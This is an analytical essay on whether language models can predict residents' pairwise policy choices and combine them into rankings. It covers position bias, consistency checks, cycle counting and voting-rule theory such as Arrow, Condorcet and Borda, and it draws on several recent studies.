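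The paper reports margins of error below 0.2 percentage points, which are too small. Half the participants made roughly 4,360 choices, and even if these were independent, the margin for an accuracy of 76.7% would be about ±1.3 points. The differences between GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon are therefore too small to mean much, though LLaMA-2's six-point lead is probably real.

### More than party loyalty, but perhaps mostly popularity

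The fine-tuned models beat the bundle rule, which predicts choices from party loyalty alone, in 21 of 24 comparisons. On left-wing participants' choices involving Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and each of the six fine-tuned models was right at least 80%. The rule did better in the other three comparisons, which all concerned left-wing participants who chose proposals from Bolsonaro's programme.

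The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate's programme, so political orientation alone doesn't explain their accuracy.

But the popularity of the proposals might explain the models' accuracy. During fine-tuning, the models saw how other people had chosen among the same 67 proposals, so they could learn which ones most people like. A model that had learned only this would beat the bundle rule on many pairs and also do well on pairs within a single programme. Gudiño and colleagues don't compare their models with a rule that always predicts the more popular proposal. BERT can't replace that baseline, because counting each proposal's wins among the training participants would very likely have beaten a coin toss.

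Data from a similar website in Chile suggest that this baseline can be strong. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used the choices of 1,991 adults among 90 proposals. It estimated each proposal's popularity from everyone's first 18 choices and used those estimates to predict each person's next two. The popularity rule was right 67.9% of the time, and adding people's demographic details raised this only to 68.7%. Several language models without fine-tuning scored between 53.0% and 61.4% on the same choices.

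Most of the fine-tuned models in Brazil were only slightly more accurate than the popularity rule was in Chile, so the published results don't show how much the Brazilian models learned about individuals. The comparison doesn't prove that they learned only which proposals were popular, because the countries and proposals differ.

### Answers that depended on the order

Without fine-tuning, the models in the Brazilian study always picked the first proposal. Fine-tuning on both orders reduced this problem but didn't remove it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon generally gave the same answer in both orders for more than 70% of pairs. The other models often fell below 70%, though their accuracy was similar.

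LLaMA-2 was among the less consistent models, which raises a doubt about its score of 76.7%. If its answers conflicted on 30% of pairs, it would have needed to be right on 88% of the others to average that score over both orders. An accuracy of 88% is slightly above the highest that seems possible if people answer policy questions as inconsistently as they do in repeated surveys. Gudiño and colleagues don't explain how their accuracy figures treat conflicting answers.

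Fuentes-Jofre and Candia found that the public Brazilian records always list the chosen proposal first. Keeping that order in a test would inflate the score of any model that favors the first position, and a model that always picked the first proposal would score 100%.

### A later test with newer models

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also used the Brazilian data to test three newer open models, without fine-tuning. They took 20 choices from each of 434 adults and asked the models about every pair in both orders. Their personas were much less detailed, with only an age band, sex and, in half of the runs, a position on a five-point political scale. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

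Conflicting pairs always average 50%, so we can also calculate from the published figures how often each model was right when its two answers agreed.

| Model | Politics in persona | Accuracy over both orders | Pairs with conflicting answers | Accuracy when answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 64% | 18% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Yes | 58% | 28% | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 65% | 23% | 70% |
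| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 62% | 26% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes, with labelled scale | 66% | 43% | 78% |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Yes | 54% | 24% | 56% |

These models did better than the untrained models of 2023 and 2024, whose answers depended only on position. But they did worse than most of the fine-tuned models, although the comparison is rough because the samples and personas differed. All three are fairly small, and stronger models might do better, especially if they could reason before answering.

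Adding political orientation to the persona lowered accuracy for every model. The prompt gave a number such as "2/5" without explaining which end of the scale was left-wing. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends for Qwen3, its accuracy rose to 66%, barely above the 65% it reached with no political information.

Labelling the scale also made Qwen3 much more sensitive to order. It was right 84% of the time when the chosen proposal came first and 48% when it came second. Someone who tested only the stored order would have concluded that the model was excellent. Qwen3 gave the same answer in both orders for 57% of pairs, and those answers were right 78% of the time, so treating the other pairs as ties would keep a useful signal.

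The simulated participants were also too similar to one another. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia mapped real and simulated people in two dimensions according to their choices, and the variance among the simulated Brazilians averaged less than a fifth of that among the real ones. The lack of detail in the personas probably caused some of this, because two people with the same three details get the same prediction for the same pair of proposals.

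### Estimating a group's preferences from a small sample

A model that learns mainly which proposals are popular may still be useful for estimating what a group wants. Gudiño and colleagues tested this by pretending that they had the choices of only some participants:

1. Draw a random sample, such as 5% of the 267 participants, or about 13 people.
2. Fine-tune a model on their choices.
3. Have the model predict the choices of another 20% of the remaining participants, or about 51 people, from their personas.
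4. Combine the real and predicted choices and calculate each proposal's win rate.
5. Compare these win rates with those from all 267 participants' real choices.

R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of win rates, measures the fit. With a 5% sample, R² was about 30% for the real choices alone and about 75% with the predictions added. With a 25% sample, adding the predictions raised R² by 7 to 10 percentage points. Taking a majority vote among the models' predictions worked no better than using a single model.

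The win rates from the small sample left plenty of room for improvement because they were noisy. Thirteen people make about 430 choices, so each proposal appears only about 13 times, compared with about 260 in the full sample, and one changed answer moves its win rate by nearly eight points. The model can reduce this noise by using information about Brazilian politics from its training and by treating similar proposals alike.

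A conventional statistical model might achieve some of the same gain by pulling extreme win rates towards the average or by using each proposal's topic. Gudiño and colleagues compared their method only with the raw sample and with giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a summary of the favoured candidate's programme, so it is unknown whether their method outperforms simpler ones.

R² for the group results didn't depend much on whether the personas included education, sex, location or political orientation, which is what we would expect if the models were mostly learning which proposals were popular. Predicting more choices by people already in the sample helped more than predicting the choices of new people. Gudiño and colleagues suggest that this is because a person's previous choices contain information that demographics don't.

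### Whose choices the models predicted less well

All six fine-tuned models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. Three models were also slightly more accurate for younger people. LLaMA-2, Mistral and Falcon were more accurate for women, while LLaMA-3 and Gemma were more accurate for men.

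The volunteers leaned left, so the models might have had fewer conservative examples to learn from. When Gudiño and colleagues retrained them on equal numbers of examples from each group, the differences remained. The paper's significance tests probably overstate the certainty, for the same reason that its margins of error are too small, but the pattern for politics and education was the same in every model.

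These differences could distort a group ranking even when average accuracy is high. If errors push conservatives' predicted choices towards the sample's most popular proposals, the proposals that conservatives particularly like will rank too low.

### Pairs are not yet a tested ranking

The Brazilian results show that fine-tuned models can predict a person's choice between two proposals about 70% of the time, but not that they can rank all 67 proposals for that person. Each participant answered only about 33 of the 2,211 possible questions, or 1.5%, so there was no full ranking to compare with a prediction.

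A full ranking could be more accurate than the individual answers. If a model had a 76.7% chance of being right on every pair, and its errors on different pairs were independent, counting each proposal's wins against the 66 others would cancel many of the errors. We estimate that the resulting ranking would put about 90% of pairs in the right order. But if the model consistently misjudges the person, for example by predicting as if they care about farming when they don't, the same error affects many pairs and counting wins doesn't remove it. In the extreme case, where all the predictions fit a single wrong ranking, counting wins reproduces that ranking and accuracy stays at 76.7%.

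To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need to have people rank perhaps 15 or 20 proposals, then compare each person's ranking with one built from the model's pairwise predictions. In the 2026 thesis, Gudiño-Rosero repeats the original results without testing newer models, and still considers language models not ready for use in a complete augmented democracy system.

### Scoring each proposal on its own

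A tester can instead ask the model to score each proposal separately, and then sort the proposals by score. For 67 proposals, this takes 67 prompts instead of 4,422. It also avoids conflicting answers when the order of a pair is swapped, because each prompt contains only one proposal.

In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025, revised 2026), Zambrano, Contet and colleagues tested this approach on six city votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw, each with 39 to 183 projects on the ballot. They wanted to help officials screen large numbers of submissions, so they predicted each project's total votes instead of individual ballots and used no personas. They gave GPT-4o mini or Mistral Large 3 each project's title and cost, plus its district in two of the cities, and asked how many votes the project would receive. They then compared the resulting ranking with the real one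 using Kendall's tau.

| Earlier results included in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Every project from the previous vote | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Only the most similar projects | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.56 |

When the language models scored each project separately, with similar past projects in the prompt, they put between 67% and 78% of project pairs in the right order. The best conventional statistical model for each vote had a rank correlation (tau) between 0.30 and 0.44. When Zambrano and colleagues instead showed the language models the whole list and asked them to pick the most popular projects, the results were close to random, even with information from the previous vote.

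Scoring proposals separately works well only if the model has a sense of scale. Without past results, Mistral sorted Toulouse's projects into a few classes and predicted the same number of votes for every project in a class, which left many ties. Its estimates were also far from the real totals. Examples from the previous vote largely corrected this, but a city holding its first vote would have none.

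Memorised results could explain some of the accuracy, because the votes took place between 2017 and 2024. Zambrano and colleagues found that the models couldn't reproduce the descriptions, costs or districts of projects in Toulouse and Wrocław. They didn't report the same check for Warsaw, where Mistral did best without any past results.

The predicted rankings were also too rough to replace a vote. In tests that added project descriptions to the prompts, a shortlist would have had to include at least 140 of Toulouse's 183 projects to contain all 72 winners, compared with about 132 on average for a random ranking.

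Nobody appears to have compared scoring proposals separately with asking about them in pairs, using the same people's policy choices. Zambrano and colleagues expect pairwise questions to be more accurate and suggest using them only for the projects that score highest. In Toulouse, the top 30% would be 55 projects, or 1,485 pairs, compared with 16,653 pairs for the full list. Scoring every project and then asking about each of the 1,485 pairs in both orders would take 3,153 prompts, while asking about all pairs in both orders would take 33,306. But this method would leave a popular project out of the pairwise questions if its initial score was too low, so a city using it should set a generous cutoff.

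## Checking whether the pairwise answers form an order

Ordinary mistakes can produce cycles in pairwise answers even when the person whose choices the model predicts has a clear ranking. A tester who finds cycles therefore needs to know how many to expect from mistakes alone.

### How many cycles ordinary mistakes produce

Suppose a resident of Aarau ranks the cinema first, the pumps second and the garden third. A model gets each of the three pairs wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Its answers can form a cycle in two ways:

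- It gets only the cinema and the garden the wrong way round. The cinema then beats the pumps, the pumps beat the garden and the garden beats the cinema. This has probability *e*(1 − *e*)².
- It gets that pair right and the other two wrong, which reverses all three of those results. This has probability *e*²(1 − *e*).

The probability of a cycle is the sum:

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)[(1 − *e*) + *e*] = *e*(1 − *e*)

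For a model that answers at random, *e* is 0.5 and the formula correctly gives 25%. The best fine-tuned model in the Brazilian experiment got 23.3% of pairs wrong, so the formula gives 0.233 × 0.767 = 17.9%. Multiplying this percentage by the number of triples (sets of three options) gives the expected number of cycles.

| Options | Triples | Expected cycles at 23.3% error | Expected cycles from coin tosses |
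|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 21 | 30 |
| 33 | 5,456 | 975 | 1,364 |
| 67 | 47,905 | 8,561 | 11,976 |

A model of this accuracy would therefore normally produce hundreds of cycles on a 33-project ballot if its errors were independent and equally likely on every pair.

Real errors are more common between options of similar appeal. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a formula that allows for this. If the error rates are *e*₁ for cinema and pumps, *e*₂ for pumps and garden, and *e*₃ for cinema and garden, the probability of a cycle is

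(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)*e*₃ + *e*₁*e*₂(1 − *e*₃)

If the error rate is 30% on each of the two close pairs and 10% on the distant one, the average is still 23.3%, but the probability of a cycle falls to 13%. For 33 options spaced evenly on a Bradley–Terry scale, with the same average error, we estimate that about 12% of triples, or roughly 630, would be cyclic.

Errors can also share a cause, such as a wrong idea of what the resident cares about. If the errors are all consistent with a single wrong ranking, a model could be wrong on 23.3% of pairs and still produce no cycles.

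### Checks to run before building a ranking

The simplest check is to ask the same question several times in identical words. If the model picks the cinema over the garden in six runs out of ten, we learn little about that pair from a single answer. At temperature zero the answers will hardly vary, so this check requires a higher temperature or access to the model's probabilities.

Repeating the same question reveals much of the instability in pairwise judgments, but less of it in longer lists. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) had a small fine-tuned model judge the same document's relevance 30 times. When the document appeared with one other, random variation accounted for about 76% of the variance in the model's judgments, and the order of the documents for 16%. Order's share rose to 36% when the document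 appeared with nine others. These shares are approximate because the sources of variation overlap.

The next check is to swap the two options, which can change an entire ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty, in six sets that ran from severe to mild. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, with reasoning switched off, instead of repeating questions. Swapping the order changed the ranking of the principles, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. A tester should therefore combine both orders before looking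 for cycles.

The third check is to count the cyclic triples, which requires only each option's number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples, so

cyclic triples = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*(*s* − 1)/2

If five proposals win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their pairwise comparisons, one proposal beats both others in 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of the ten triples, and the remaining two triples are cyclic.

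Pokharel and colleagues use the coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940. It is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. Five options allow at most five cycles, so the example scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Answers chosen by coin toss average 0.5 with five options but only 0.09 with 33, so the coefficient, like raw accuracy, is hard to compare across menus of different sizes. The share of triples that are cyclic is easier to compare because coin tosses average 25% for any number of options.

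A tester can estimate the share of triples that form cycles from a random subset of the options. When Pokharel and colleagues drew random subsets of different sizes from their data, the share stayed roughly constant, which supports this shortcut. But a random subset contains a random sample of the triples, so its expected share is about the same whatever causes the cycles. The result is therefore little evidence for their conclusion that the models' errors don't depend on how far apart two options are.

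The last check uses percentages instead of majorities. If the cinema beats the pumps in 70% of runs and the pumps beat the garden in 80%, strong stochastic transitivity requires the cinema to beat the garden in at least 80%, the larger of the two. The cinema's lead over the garden should be the sum of the other two leads, which should make that comparison the easiest of the three. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 90% here. If the cinema beats the garden in only 65% of runs, the majorities still form an order, but the answers violate strong stochastic transitivity by 15 percentage points.

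### One noisy ranking or several rankings

Researchers disagree about what causes these inconsistencies. Some think a model has a single scale of preference and applies it with some noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, support this view with tests of 23 models on 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave each event an average utility and its own amount of random variation, then predicted which of two events a model would choose. The predictions matched larger models' choices better, and in the largest models, less than 1% of triples were cyclic. They also applied the method to 150 US policy proposals.

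The events in the main test differ greatly in importance, so many comparisons should have been easy. A ballot of small city projects would probably produce more cycles because it has many more close pairs. The main tests also measured the models' own stated preferences, without a persona.

Chawla and colleagues argue that one noisy ranking isn't enough. They tested seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks of 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

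To find out how many violations of strong stochastic transitivity could be explained by noise, the researchers ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve relating the gap between two items to the probability that the higher one wins. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve. In nearly every case, the models had more violations than the simulations, even when the researchers fixed the order and the wording. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

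Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several coherent rankings. Suppose that for 60% of questions a model treats a resident as a film lover, who ranks the cinema first, the pumps second and the garden third. For the other 40% it treats the resident as a practical person, who ranks the pumps first, the garden second and the cinema third. The pumps always beat the garden, and the cinema beats each of the others 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the cinema to beat the garden every time. If the model picks one of the two rankings at random for each question, its answers to the three questions form a cycle 24% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses.

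In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one, which looks like confusion about a fact.

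Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on all four tasks, but the fitted mixture had only one ranking on three of them. Something other than a mixture of rankings must have caused the violations on those three tasks.

The test also assumes equal noise for every item, which Mazeika and colleagues don't. Suppose the cinema, pumps and garden have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a spread of 0.1 for the first two and 5 for the garden. The cinema beats the pumps almost every time and the pumps beat the garden 58% of the time, but the cinema beats the garden only 66% of the time. A single scale with unequal noise can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity. Such a scale cannot produce a cycle of majorities like GPT-OSS 20B's, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

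Wasson and colleagues use another test that helps to separate the explanations. If answers come from a mixture of rankings, then for any three options

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

In any one ranking, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so the left side is never more than 1. Averaging over several rankings can't raise it above 1. The table shows the test results for four patterns of answers.

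| Cinema over pumps | Pumps over garden | Cinema over garden | Majorities form an order | Strong stochastic transitivity | Could be a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 80% | 65% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |

Wasson and colleagues had 60 sets of answers, one for each combination of model, severity and presentation order. In 36 of them, the majority answers formed an order. With seven principles, coin tosses would produce an order only about 0.2% of the time, so the models' answers had some structure. But in only eight sets the model picked the higher-ranked principle with at least 90% probability on every pair, and only 13 sets could have come from a mixture of rankings.

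In Mazeika and colleagues' model, each random draw of utilities puts the options in some order, so the model is a mixture of rankings, as is Chawla and colleagues' model. Neither can reproduce the exact percentages in the 47 sets that failed the mixture test. However, the test is so strict that even percentages of 100%, 100% and 99% would fail. Each set also used only one presentation order, so position effects may have caused some failures.

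The evidence so far suggests that a single ranking is a useful approximation for many models but misses real patterns in how their answers vary. Nobody appears to have run these tests on predictions of which policy proposal a described resident would choose. A persona might reduce the mixing by specifying whose preferences to use, or it might leave several interpretations open.

### Does consistency mean accuracy?

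Cycles set only a weak lower limit on a model's errors. If a resident's real preferences are transitive, at least one of the three answers in every cyclic triple is wrong. The error rate is therefore at least a third of the share of cyclic triples. If 6% of triples are cyclic, at least 2% of answers are wrong, but the true figure could be far higher.

Pokharel and colleagues studied consistency in decisions about scarce services. Three small models compared people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis and judged who was more vulnerable. The data covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The models also compared 500 emergency patients and judged who should be seen first. The researchers sampled 40% of the pairs, built a ranking, and repeated this with a new sample.

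Llama 3 8B was the most consistent model on all four datasets, with coefficients from 0.87 to 0.93. Across the three models, about 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic. Qwen2.5 7B had the most cycles on three of the datasets, but its rankings were the most similar between the two runs. For families, Kendall's tau between its two rankings was 0.93, compared with 0.88 for Llama. For emergency patients, the two models' tau values differed by only 0.002, which is too small to mean much.

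The number of cycles and the agreement between runs can point to different conclusions because they measure different faults. A model that used a new random ranking for every run would produce no cycles, but its rankings would disagree. If it instead repeated the same cyclic answers, the resulting ranking would be stable but based on contradictions. Asking about more pairs should help when there are few cycles but the rankings differ between runs, but it won't make the answers consistent when there are many cycles.

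Neither measure shows whether a ranking is right. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations, more consistent answers produced more accurate rankings, but every simulated error was a random departure from the true order. They report no accuracy figures for the real cases and note that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) compared rankings built from six models' pairwise verdicts with rankings based on human ratings. The models compared 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. Each model judged each of its pairs in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties.

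Gemma 3 4B was the weakest judge by the usual measures. On the school texts, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet its ranking was almost as good, correlating at 0.676 with the human ranking, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5.4 nano. Gemma's verdict stayed the same after the texts were swapped for 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and 46% of the most distant quarter, and these consistent verdicts were enough to recover the broad order. On the other pairs, it almost always picked the first text, so counting both orders cancelled the bias.

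Consistent answers also didn't guarantee a good ranking. GPT-5.4 mini and nano were about equally consistent on the school texts (80% and 78%), but mini's ranking was much closer to the human one, with a correlation of 0.825.

Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with ranking quality (0.90). For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which could be due to chance with so few observations. Distant pairs matter more because swapping the 15th and 16th proposals barely changes a ranking, whereas putting the worst proposal above the best is a serious error. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that each agreed with people on 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell mainly on distant pairs recovered much worse rankings than the others.

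A city may still care a lot about close pairs. If the budget covers 17 projects, the comparison between the 17th and 18th decides which of them gets built. Gemma's broad ranking would be a poor basis for that decision. The city also needs some real votes to identify the distant pairs, because sorting pairs by the model's own win rates would carry over its mistakes.

A model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. Even ranking proposals alphabetically would pass all four checks. Suppose a model ranks sports projects first for every young man, followed by transport and then culture. It gives the same answers each time, regardless of the order in which the options are presented, and never produces a cycle. But it gets most comparisons wrong for a young man who loves the cinema and dislikes sport.

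The answers from Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's popularity rule can't form a cycle, but the rule was wrong about nearly a third of people's choices in Chile. A model that relies heavily on party stereotypes could look equally coherent. Detecting this kind of error requires comparing the answers with people's real choices.

### Repairing inconsistent answers

The most common fix is to fit a single scale, usually a Bradley–Terry one, and rank the options by estimated strength. This always produces an order, even when the answers don't form one. Suppose the cinema beats the pumps, the pumps beat the garden and the garden beats the cinema, each in 90% of runs. By symmetry, the fitted strengths are equal, so the scale implies a 50% chance for each pair. Someone who saw only the scale would think the model was indifferent, when its answers were decisive and contradictory. The tester should therefore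 publish the share of cyclic triples alongside the ranking, and show how well the scale reproduces the original percentages.

Averaging different sets of questions can also hide contradictions. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking of moral principles. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, that ranking didn't match the one from any individual set. A city that averages over many personas could likewise get a clear ranking that none of its residents hold.

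Another repair is to discard the least consistent answers. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, developed a version of this for ranking language models by the quality of their responses:

1. Write several rewordings of each prompt.
2. Compare all the models' responses to each version.
3. Discard the versions whose comparisons contain too many cycles.
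4. Fit one scale to the remaining comparisons.

Discarding inconsistent answers can remove those that depend on an unlucky choice of words. But the remaining answers look more consistent partly because the tester selected them for consistency, so the tester should report how many answers they discarded and how many cycles there were beforehand. The filter also can't remove stereotypes, which produce no cycles. In a city vote, it could even favour them. If predictions for residents with unusual combinations of views contain more cycles, discarding those predictions would remove these residents from the result.

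A tester can also keep close comparisons and report them as ties. The Davidson model, which Huang and colleagues use for this, extends the Bradley–Terry model. For two options of strength *a* and *b*, the probability of a tie is

*ν*√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*))

where *ν* controls how common ties are. If *ν* is 1, two equally strong options tie 33% of the time. An option of strength 3 ties with one of strength 1 about 30% of the time, wins 52% and loses 17%.

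Ties make some apparent contradictions reasonable. If the garden ties with the pumps and the pumps tie with the cinema, the cinema can still beat the garden, because each of the first two differences may be too small for the model to detect while their sum is large enough. Most of the inconsistent triples in Brocai and Becker's data were of this kind, and none were cycles in which every pair had a clear winner.

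But a tie doesn't show why the model failed to choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick the option labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. They interpret this as indifference, because treating such answers as 50–50 predicted the models' other choices more accurately. When a model is predicting a resident's choice, the same pattern may only mean that the persona lacks the relevant facts. A resident who cares a lot about the herb garden could appear in the results to have no preference because the survey never asked about gardening.

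## Combining predictions into a collective ranking

A city that has predicted how each resident would rank the proposals still needs a rule for combining those rankings into one list. Majority rule is the obvious choice for two proposals, but when there are three or more, reasonable rules can produce different lists from the same rankings. Ranking many options would therefore remain difficult even if every prediction were correct.

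### Why two options are special

In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions:

- It produces a winner or a tie for every possible set of votes.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
- If an option is ahead or tied and one voter switches towards it, that option wins.

Other familiar rules break at least one of these conditions. Requiring two-thirds support for a change favours the status quo, and giving the chair a casting vote favours one voter.

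The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority rule can fail when there are three options. Suppose three residents of Aarau have these preferences:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cinema | Pumps | Garden |
| 2 | Pumps | Garden | Cinema |
| 3 | Garden | Cinema | Pumps |

Two of the three residents prefer the cinema to the pumps, two prefer the pumps to the garden, and two prefer the garden to the cinema. Each resident has a clear ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. A cycle in a group's preferences can therefore occur without any prediction errors, unlike a cycle in a model's answers for one person with a clear ranking.

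The risk of a cycle grows with the number of options. If every possible ranking were equally common in a large electorate, the chance that no option beats all the others would be about 9% with three options, 25% with five and 49% with ten. Real voters usually agree more than that, which makes cycles rarer. Cycles also can't occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie on a single line, such as a tax rate from low to high, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. A ballot that mixes cinemas, bicycle pumps and gardens has no such line, so cycles can still occur.

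In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid this kind of trouble completely. When there are at least three options and two voters, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It always produces a collective ranking, with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
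- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

May's theorem and Condorcet's example together explain much of why this happens. The fourth condition requires the rule to settle each pair using only the votes on that pair. If the rule also treats all voters equally and all options equally, and responds to changes in votes as May required, it must use majority rule for every pair, and Condorcet's three ballots then produce a cycle. Arrow's result is stronger because it doesn't require equal treatment of voters or options. Even rules that give some voters more influence fail, unless one voter always decides.

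Economists also call Arrow's fourth condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns how a rule combines many people's rankings, whereas the Plackett–Luce property of the same name concerns how one person chooses.

### One set of ballots, three rules

Suppose 11 residents each rank all three options. Five rank the cinema first, the pumps second and the garden third. Four rank the pumps first, the garden second and the cinema third. Two rank the garden first, the cinema second and the pumps third. The cinema beats the pumps 7 to 4, the pumps beat the garden 9 to 2, and the garden beats the cinema 6 to 5.

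| Rule | How it ranks the options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | By points: 2 for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third | Pumps (13), cinema (12), garden (8) |
| Copeland | By the number of majority contests each option wins | Three-way tie, with one win each |
| Kemeny | By finding the order that agrees with the most individual pairwise preferences | Cinema, pumps, garden |

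The 11 ballots contain 33 pairwise preferences. The order cinema, pumps, garden agrees with 7 + 9 + 5 = 21 of them, and the next best order, pumps, garden, cinema, agrees with 19. Kemeny's rule in effect breaks the cycle by overruling the narrowest majority, the garden's 6–5 win over the cinema. For 33 projects, optimisation software can usually find the best order without checking every possible order.

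Pairwise predictions are usually combined by ranking options by win rate. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count when every voter compares every pair, so anyone who uses it has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. Here, the pumps win 13 of their 22 comparisons (59%) and the cinema wins 12 (55%).

If the city removed the garden from the ballot, the cinema would beat the pumps by 7 to 4. With the garden included, the Borda count ranks the pumps above the cinema, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. This violates Arrow's fourth condition, which the Copeland and Kemeny rules can also violate on some ballots.

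The rules also respond differently to prediction errors. Suppose a model wrongly puts the cinema above the garden for one of the four residents who rank the pumps first. The cinema now beats the garden by 6 to 5, and Copeland's three-way tie becomes a clear order, with the cinema first. The Borda count changes from a narrow win for the pumps to a tie between the pumps and the cinema, at 13 points each. The Kemeny order stays the same. A city can apply all three rules to the same ballots to see how much its own result depends on the rule.

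Predicted ballots may hide some of these disagreements. The simulated Brazilians in Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's test were much more alike than the real participants, and similar voters are less likely to produce cycles. Rules that all agree on the predicted ballots might therefore disagree on the real ones.

### When individual errors cancel

Suppose 55% of residents prefer the cinema to the pumps and 45% prefer the pumps. A model predicts each resident's choice and gets 25% of each group wrong. It correctly assigns 41.25% of all residents to the cinema and wrongly assigns another 11.25%, for a total of 52.5%. The cinema still wins, but its lead falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

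If the model instead gets 25% of the cinema's supporters wrong but only 5% of the pumps' supporters, predicted support for the cinema is 41.25% + 2.25% = 43.5%, so the cinema loses.

| | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema supporters predicted wrongly | 25% | 25% |
| Pumps supporters predicted wrongly | 25% | 5% |
| Individual predictions that are right | 75% | 84% |
| Predicted support for the cinema | 52.5% | 43.5% |
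| Predicted winner | Cinema | Pumps |

The second model is more accurate about individuals and still picks the wrong winner. For the total, what matters is how many errors go in each direction. If *s* is the true support for the cinema, and *a* and *b* are the error rates among its supporters and its opponents, then

predicted support = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

The errors cancel exactly when *sa* = (1 − *s*)*b*, that is, when the model moves as many people away from the cinema as towards it. When the two error rates are equal and below 50%, the formula always gives the right winner but shrinks the lead. A smaller lead is harder to detect, and identifying the leader at 52.5% as reliably as at 55% takes about four times as many people.

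Predicting more people's choices reduces random variation but not the second model's bias. With a million simulated residents, that model's estimate for the cinema would still be 43.5%, and it would look very precise.

### Why small biases matter more on a long list

If 33 projects have win rates spread evenly from 20% to 80%, the 32 gaps between neighbours are each 60/32 ≈ 1.9 percentage points. Even spacing is a favourable assumption, because uneven spacing over the same range would put some neighbours closer together.

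Overestimating one project by 2 points moves it up one place, and overestimating it by 10 points moves it up five. Errors can also affect whole categories. If a model overestimates every sports project by 2 points and underestimates every cultural project by 2 points, a sports project can overtake cultural projects up to two places above it.

The broad order is much more reliable. The 11th project has a win rate of about 61% and the 23rd has about 39%, so only a relative error of more than 22 points would swap them. Biases that scramble the order within each third would still leave the top and bottom thirds separate.

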